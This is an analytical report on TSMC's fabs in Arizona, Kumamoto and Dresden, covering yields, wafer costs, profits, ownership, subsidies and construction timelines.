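In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC Arizona, said its early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. This was a surprise after two years of gloomy reports. It is good evidence that American workers could run the process, but weaker evidence that Arizona was the better fab.

Patel and colleagues note that TSMC had been making 4-nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years and had already worked out the best settings. Arizona also began with small chips for Apple and AMD, of around 100 square millimetres, while Nvidia's largest processors, which TSMC was making in Tainan, measure close to 800. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly *e* to the power of −*AD*, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one defect per 1,000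 square millimetres, the yield is about 90% for a chip of 100 square millimetres, 86% for one of 150 and only 45% for one of 800. A modest difference in chip size would therefore be enough to produce Cassidy's four-point gap. Cassidy may have compared chips of the same size. Chip size would then not explain the gap, but Arizona would still have had the advantage of a mature process.

### What a wafer costs

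Chang called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". Patel and colleagues describe items that make the Arizona fab many times more expensive than fabs in Taiwan. The difference per wafer seems to be much smaller. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights estimated in March 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. That July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more. The two figures need not match, because Su was describing the price to customers rather than TSMC's own costs.

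The gap is small because machines account for most of the cost of a wafer, well over two-thirds by Hutcheson's estimate, and they cost about the same in both places. Labour accounts for less than 2% because fabs are heavily automated. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process in Taiwan, of which $7,000 pays for machines, $200 for labour and $2,800 for the building, materials and power. If labour costs twice as much in Arizona and the building, materials and power cost 25% more, the wafer costs $10,900 there, or 9% more.

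An underused fab would be a much bigger problem than high wages. TSMC has to pay for the machines however many wafers it makes, so at 70% of capacity the machine cost in this example rises from $7,000 to $10,000 per wafer. That $3,000 increase is more than three times what the higher price of labour, buildings and materials adds. Low yields have a similar effect, because TSMC also pays to make the defective chips. The AI boom helped Arizona a great deal by giving TSMC enough orders to keep the fab busy.

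These estimates leave out the cost of turning a wafer into a finished product. 何 (2026) reported in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* that some AI chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

### Profits, and who pays

TSMC Arizona first made a profit in the first quarter of 2025, but its results were erratic for the rest of that year.

| Quarter | Profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|
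| First quarter of 2025 | 0.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.23 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.04 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 11.37 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 18.81 |

After profits fell 99% in the third quarter of 2025, institutional investors expected the cost of equipping the second fab to keep profits low in the short term, according to Taiwan News. Instead, profits recovered the next quarter. The gas outage explains the quick recovery better, because ruined wafers are a one-off loss, while rising equipment costs would have reduced that quarter's profits too.

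The profit of about $600 million in the first quarter of 2026 was larger than the profit for all of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto unit fab swings to profit in Q1*. Little of it came from new subsidies, since TSMC received only NT$505 million from the American, Japanese and German governments combined that quarter, nearly 99% less than a year earlier. Older subsidies may still raise the reported profit if they reduced the fab's recorded cost, because TSMC would then deduct less depreciation each year. A subsidiary's profit also depends on how its parent divides shared costs such as research.

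Arizona's profit fell slightly in the second quarter of 2026 while its revenue passed NT$40 billion, about 3.3% of TSMC's total, 何 reported. Over the first half of the year, Arizona contributed about 2.4% of TSMC's net profit, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits*. This suggests that Arizona earns somewhat less on its sales than the rest of the company, although the periods differ and 何 put its shares of both revenue and profit above 3% in the first quarter. The second fab could reduce profits again when it opens, because TSMC must start writing off the cost of the machines before the fab is running at full capacity.

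Customers are paying for part of the difference. In her November 2025 feature, Cheng cited people briefed on the matter who said TSMC had told clients it would raise prices for processes more advanced than 5 nm from 2026, mainly because of the cost of expanding overseas. In October 2026, Wei said prices vary with the technology and where TSMC makes the chips, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. New overseas fabs and the start of 2-nm production were still diluting TSMC's margins, but it expected a gross margin of up to 67% in the fourth quarter. With margins that high, TSMC could absorb a 10% difference in wafer costs even if its customers refused to pay more.

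## The plants in Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC shares ownership of its plants in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany, with companies that buy its chips, whereas it owns its Arizona subsidiary outright. It planned both plants around older manufacturing processes than Arizona's because their main customers make cars, industrial equipment and image sensors.

### How Japan won its first fab

In June 2021 four people told Nikkei Asia that TSMC was considering a fab near Sony's plant in Kumamoto that could switch between processes such as 28 nm and 16 nm. The article survives in KrASIA's republished copy, *TSMC eyes plans for first chip plant in Japan*. It added detail to a report the month before in the newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun about a possible Japanese fab. In July C.C. Wei, then TSMC's chief executive, confirmed that the company was studying a plant in Japan, according to Caixin's *TSMC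 Confirms Talks to Build Japan Chip Plant* (2021).

The sources were right about the place and the technology, but two of them wrongly expected TSMC to own the fab alone, to avoid conflicts of interest. Bloomberg later reported, in an article the Taipei Times carried, that TSMC had insisted on Sony's involvement and that the two companies had a basic framework by May 2021, before Nikkei Asia's story appeared.

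Nikkei Asia attributed TSMC's choice of Japan to the country's long effort to attract the company. TSMC formed a research alliance with the University of Tokyo in 2019, and in 2021 it announced a centre in Tsukuba, near Tokyo, to work on stacking chips. KrASIA's *Japan's wooing of TSMC pays off with USD 7 billion chip plant* reproduces this account under the byline "Nikkei Asia", as does the copy of the June story. Because neither names Li, they are not evidence of her work.

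Japan's courtship of TSMC probably mattered less than Sony and the subsidy. Japanese companies provided only 4.7% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, which was a weak commercial reason to build a fab there. But TSMC already helped produce the camera sensors that Sony sells to Apple, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was offering billions of dollars. Nikkei Asia also asked whether Japanese companies would be dependable clients, a concern that turned out to be reasonable.

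### Sony's part in JASM

TSMC holds about 86.5% of JASM, Sony 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%, under terms that Toyota and its partners announced in February 2024. TSMC therefore controls the company. The other shareholders provide some of the money and have a reason to buy from it.

Sony's local help mattered more than its 6% stake. Sony had made sensors in the town of Kikuyo since 2001, and in 2018 the town set aside 21.3 hectares, hoping Sony would expand. Sony approached Kikuyo about the land in July 2021, and most residents learned only months later that the fab would be TSMC's. Sony also helped secure water, electricity, engineers and permits, much of which TSMC had to secure itself in Phoenix.

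The builder Kajima broke ground in April 2022 and rushed to hire 7,000 workers. A recruiter told Bloomberg that a job that normally paid ¥30,000 paid ¥50,000 at the TSMC site. Work went on around the clock, and residents called the site the "nightless castle". Chiang and Li reported in *TSMC's Kumamoto fab faces early headwinds as regional ecosystem expands* that TSMC opened the fab in February 2024 and began production that December. That met the schedule TSMC had set in 2022.

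### The second Kumamoto fab

The partners planned to start building a second fab by the end of 2024 and open it by the end of 2027. Chiang and Wang (2025) report in *TSMC's second Kumamoto fab to break ground after July 2025* that the start slipped to early 2025 and then to the second half of the year. Wei blamed traffic around the site.

Traffic was a real problem in Kikuyo, a farming town of 44,000 people where Bloomberg described chronic gridlock in early 2024. But TSMC announced the second fab in the same month as Bloomberg's report, so it presumably knew about the roads. Fortune noted that TSMC's American plans also made production in Japan less urgent. According to DIGITIMES, a TSMC director who heads Taiwan's National Development Council denied in August 2025 that the company would give Kumamoto a lower priority because of Arizona. Weak demand for car chips is another possible reason,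 and what TSMC did next makes it more plausible.

In February 2026 TSMC announced that the second fab would make 3-nm chips for AI instead of the less advanced chips originally planned. Part of Nikkei Asia's story is available as Caixin's *TSMC to Make Advanced AI Chips at New Japanese Plant* (2026), again without a reporter's name. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun put the new investment at $17 billion, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026).

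TSMC now plans a more advanced but much smaller second fab. Taiwan's economics ministry approved a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, Tseng reported. METI's approval on 16 October 2026 covers a first phase of only 6,000, starting in December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). TSMC intends to add more capacity if Japan provides more money, but METI has not settled the amount. On the same day, METI accepted a change at the first fab, which will stop making 12-nm and 16-nm chips and cut planned capacity from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000.

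The two fabs' approved plans now total 51,000 wafers a month, about half the earlier 103,000. METI attributes the cut at the second fab to the switch to higher-performance chips, which are worth far more per wafer. That reason does not apply to the first fab, where TSMC is dropping the more advanced of the fab's two product lines, possibly because it has too few orders for those chips.

Kumamoto will get 3-nm production about six years after Taiwan and more than a year after the target for Arizona's second fab. Like Taiwan, it is also at risk from earthquakes. A magnitude 7 earthquake on 28 July 2026 halted work at both Kumamoto fabs. Chen (2026) reported that construction of the second resumed the next day. The first was operating normally again by 4 August, according to Chiang's (2026) *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*. Having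 a site there still helps TSMC's customers, because one earthquake is unlikely to stop fabs in both Taiwan and Kumamoto.

### The image-sensor plant

Sony and TSMC are also planning a joint factory for smartphone image sensors in the nearby city of Koshi. They signed a non-binding memorandum in May 2026. On 10 August Nikkei reported that they would invest about ¥1 trillion, with Sony owning about 60% and TSMC 40%, according to Wang's (2026) *Sony, TSMC to spend US$6.3 billion on Japan image sensor venture*. TSMC (2026) said the companies signed a binding agreement the next day.

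Sony plans to contribute about ¥465 billion, including a fab it has already built in Koshi, and TSMC about ¥282 billion in cash. Sony's share of the ¥747 billion total is 62%, so Nikkei's ownership figures were close. The companies are considering further investment if the Japanese government supports it, which may account for the rest of Nikkei's ¥1 trillion.

Sony will control this venture and TSMC will supply manufacturing expertise, the reverse of their roles in JASM. The companies aim to start volume production in 2029 but still need regulatory approval, and they will invest in stages, depending on demand.

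### Dresden

TSMC first mentioned a possible German fab in 2021. In December 2022 it was asking suppliers whether they could make the investments needed to support a plant in Dresden for 22-nm and 28-nm chips. The Taipei Times (2022) credited this report to the Financial Times, while *TSMC in talks to build fab in Dresden* (Manners, 2022) credited "the Nikkei". Nikkei owns the Financial Times, which may explain the mix-up, but the story does not belong on a list of Li's work.

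By March 2023 the talks with Saxony had moved on to subsidies, according to The Star's *TSMC's Germany chip plant talks hone in on government subsidies* (2023). That August, TSMC and three partners, including NXP, announced ESMC but put off the final investment decision until they knew how much public money they would get (NXP, 2023). The European Commission, which has to approve large national subsidies, cleared €5 billion of German aid in August 2024, on the day of the groundbreaking.

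TSMC owns 70% of ESMC, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Infineon and NXP design chips for cars and industry and already buy from TSMC. Bosch makes car parts and has its own fab next door. The plant will cost more than €10 billion and will eventually be able to process 40,000 wafers a month at 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm, according to TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* (2024). TSMC originally chose the same processes for the first Kumamoto fab.

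The fab needs about 2,000 skilled workers. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, wrote that TSMC had reportedly looked for engineers as far away as Poland. Saxony helped set up a training programme in Taiwan for students. Nikkei reported that TSMC had brought a few dozen Taiwanese employees and their families to Dresden, and that about 2,000 employees and family members were eventually expected to live there for at least three years. With suppliers' staff and their families, the number of newcomers was expected to reach about 15,000. The mayor, Dirk Hilbert, told Nikkei there were no organised protests against the project.

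The larger number depends on suppliers coming. Taiwanese firms were wary of Saxony because of labour shortages, unions, operating costs and doubts about subsidies, according to Lu in *TSMC alone isn't enough for German state Saxony's chip ambition*. Some also worried about the five-hour drive from Frankfurt airport. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan's Chip Industry Eyes Europe* (2024) noted that Prague, about two hours away, could be an alternative. TSMC's suppliers in Arizona had similar doubts about costs, and a fab making 40,000 wafers a month would provide only modest demand for a new chemical plant.

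ESMC celebrated the completion of the main structure on 14 September 2026. Its president said the project was on schedule and within budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). TMTPost's *台积电德国晶圆厂预计2027年底投产* reported that in late November the target for production was still the end of 2027.

That target looks tight. According to 黃, the first machines will arrive in the second half of 2027, which leaves at most six months before production. TSMC usually needs about nine months in Taiwan, and in Kumamoto it needed about a year after Kajima finished the outer walls. ESMC may produce some trial wafers by the end of 2027, but volume production could easily slip into 2028.

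### How much the public pays

The table compares the maximum direct aid, excluding loans and tax credits, with planned investment. It converts yen at about ¥150 to the dollar, the rate when Japan announced its aid for the second fab in February 2024.

| Site | Direct aid | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | €5 billion | €10 billion | 50% |
| Kumamoto, first fab | ¥476 billion ($3.2 billion) | $8.6 billion | 37% |
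| Kumamoto, second fab (original plan) | ¥732 billion ($4.9 billion) | $13.9 billion | 35% |
| Arizona, three fabs | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |

The Japanese figures come from METI, and the exchange rate comes from Mochizuki (2024). Bloomberg wrote that METI was paying for about half of the first fab, which is also reasonable, since ¥476 billion was worth $4.3 billion at the 2021 rate of about ¥110 to the dollar, or half of $8.6 billion. The yen then fell while METI's cap stayed the same. If Japan keeps its aid for the second fab at ¥732 billion, it will cover about 29% of the $17 billion for the 3-nm plan.

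Arizona's share is the hardest to determine. It is far lower when measured against TSMC's current plan, but much of that money will not be spent for years. Taiwan's government had approved only $44 billion of TSMC's American investment by September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026), and the full grant equals 15% of that.

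The grants alone understate US support, because the tax credit closes most of the gap with Japan. If three-quarters of the $65 billion qualifies, the credit adds 19 percentage points at its original rate or 26 at the current one. Total aid would then be 29–36% of the investment, about the same as in Kumamoto.

Germany is paying the most per unit of capacity. Its aid comes to about $138,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, at $1.10 to the euro, compared with $58,000 at the first Kumamoto fab as originally planned. The Dresden plant costs more to build, which explains part of the gap. METI's investment figure also leaves out operating costs, and the two fabs may divide their capacity differently between older and newer processes, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of more than two to one.

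### Did Japan go better than Arizona?

When the first Kumamoto fab opened in February 2024, TSMC had just announced another delay in Arizona. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, called the contrast "quite striking". TSMC replied that its projects in different countries were "inherently incomparable". Comparing construction times is fairer than comparing delays, because a fab with a generous schedule can be built slowly and still be on time.

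| Fab | Newest node planned | Construction start | Production start | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first | 12 nm | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | June 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Dresden | 12 nm | Late 2024 | End of 2027 (target) | About 3 years |
| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | Second half of 2025 | December 2028 (target) | 3 to 3½ years |

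TSMC built its first fab in Japan about ten months faster, partly because of the technology. Nikkei Asia described the processes planned for Kumamoto as nearly a decade old, so TSMC knew them well, and they involve fewer steps than 4 nm.

The location helped too. Kyushu was already known as "Silicon Island" for its chip industry (Lim, 2024, *Japan lost its early lead in chips*). Joanne Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, said Sony's two decades there had developed the supply chains and infrastructure that kept the project on schedule. But local firms have won only a limited share of the new spending, even though Kyushu's chip output has risen by 60% (Wang, 2026, *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*). The cluster may have helped TSMC more through its utilities and experienced workers than through local suppliers.

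These advantages do not seem to be enough. Dresden has older nodes, local partners, an established chip cluster and the largest subsidy share of the three sites, yet its fab will take longer than the first one in Kumamoto even if it opens on time. Construction workers in Japan earned about $13 an hour on average, compared with $24 in Arizona, so TSMC could afford to pay them a premium and keep the site running day and night. Doing the same in Germany or the United States would be much harder. Some Japanese workers still quit despite the high pay, frustrated by the Taiwanese staff's exacting instructions, much as workers in Phoenix complained about their Taiwanese bosses.

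The second Kumamoto fab is a closer match for Arizona because it will make 3-nm chips. It still has Sony, the cluster and Japanese labour, but TSMC expects it to take about as long as the first Arizona fab did. The first Kumamoto fab's speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Japan can build an advanced fab. Japan may still have an advantage at newer nodes, because the change of plan during construction accounts for some of the second fab's time.

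Arizona has done better at finding customers. It was profitable soon after production began, while JASM did not become profitable until the first quarter of 2026. TSMC keeps adding fabs in Phoenix to meet AI demand. In Kumamoto, it has cut the first fab's planned output and redesigned the second to meet that demand too.
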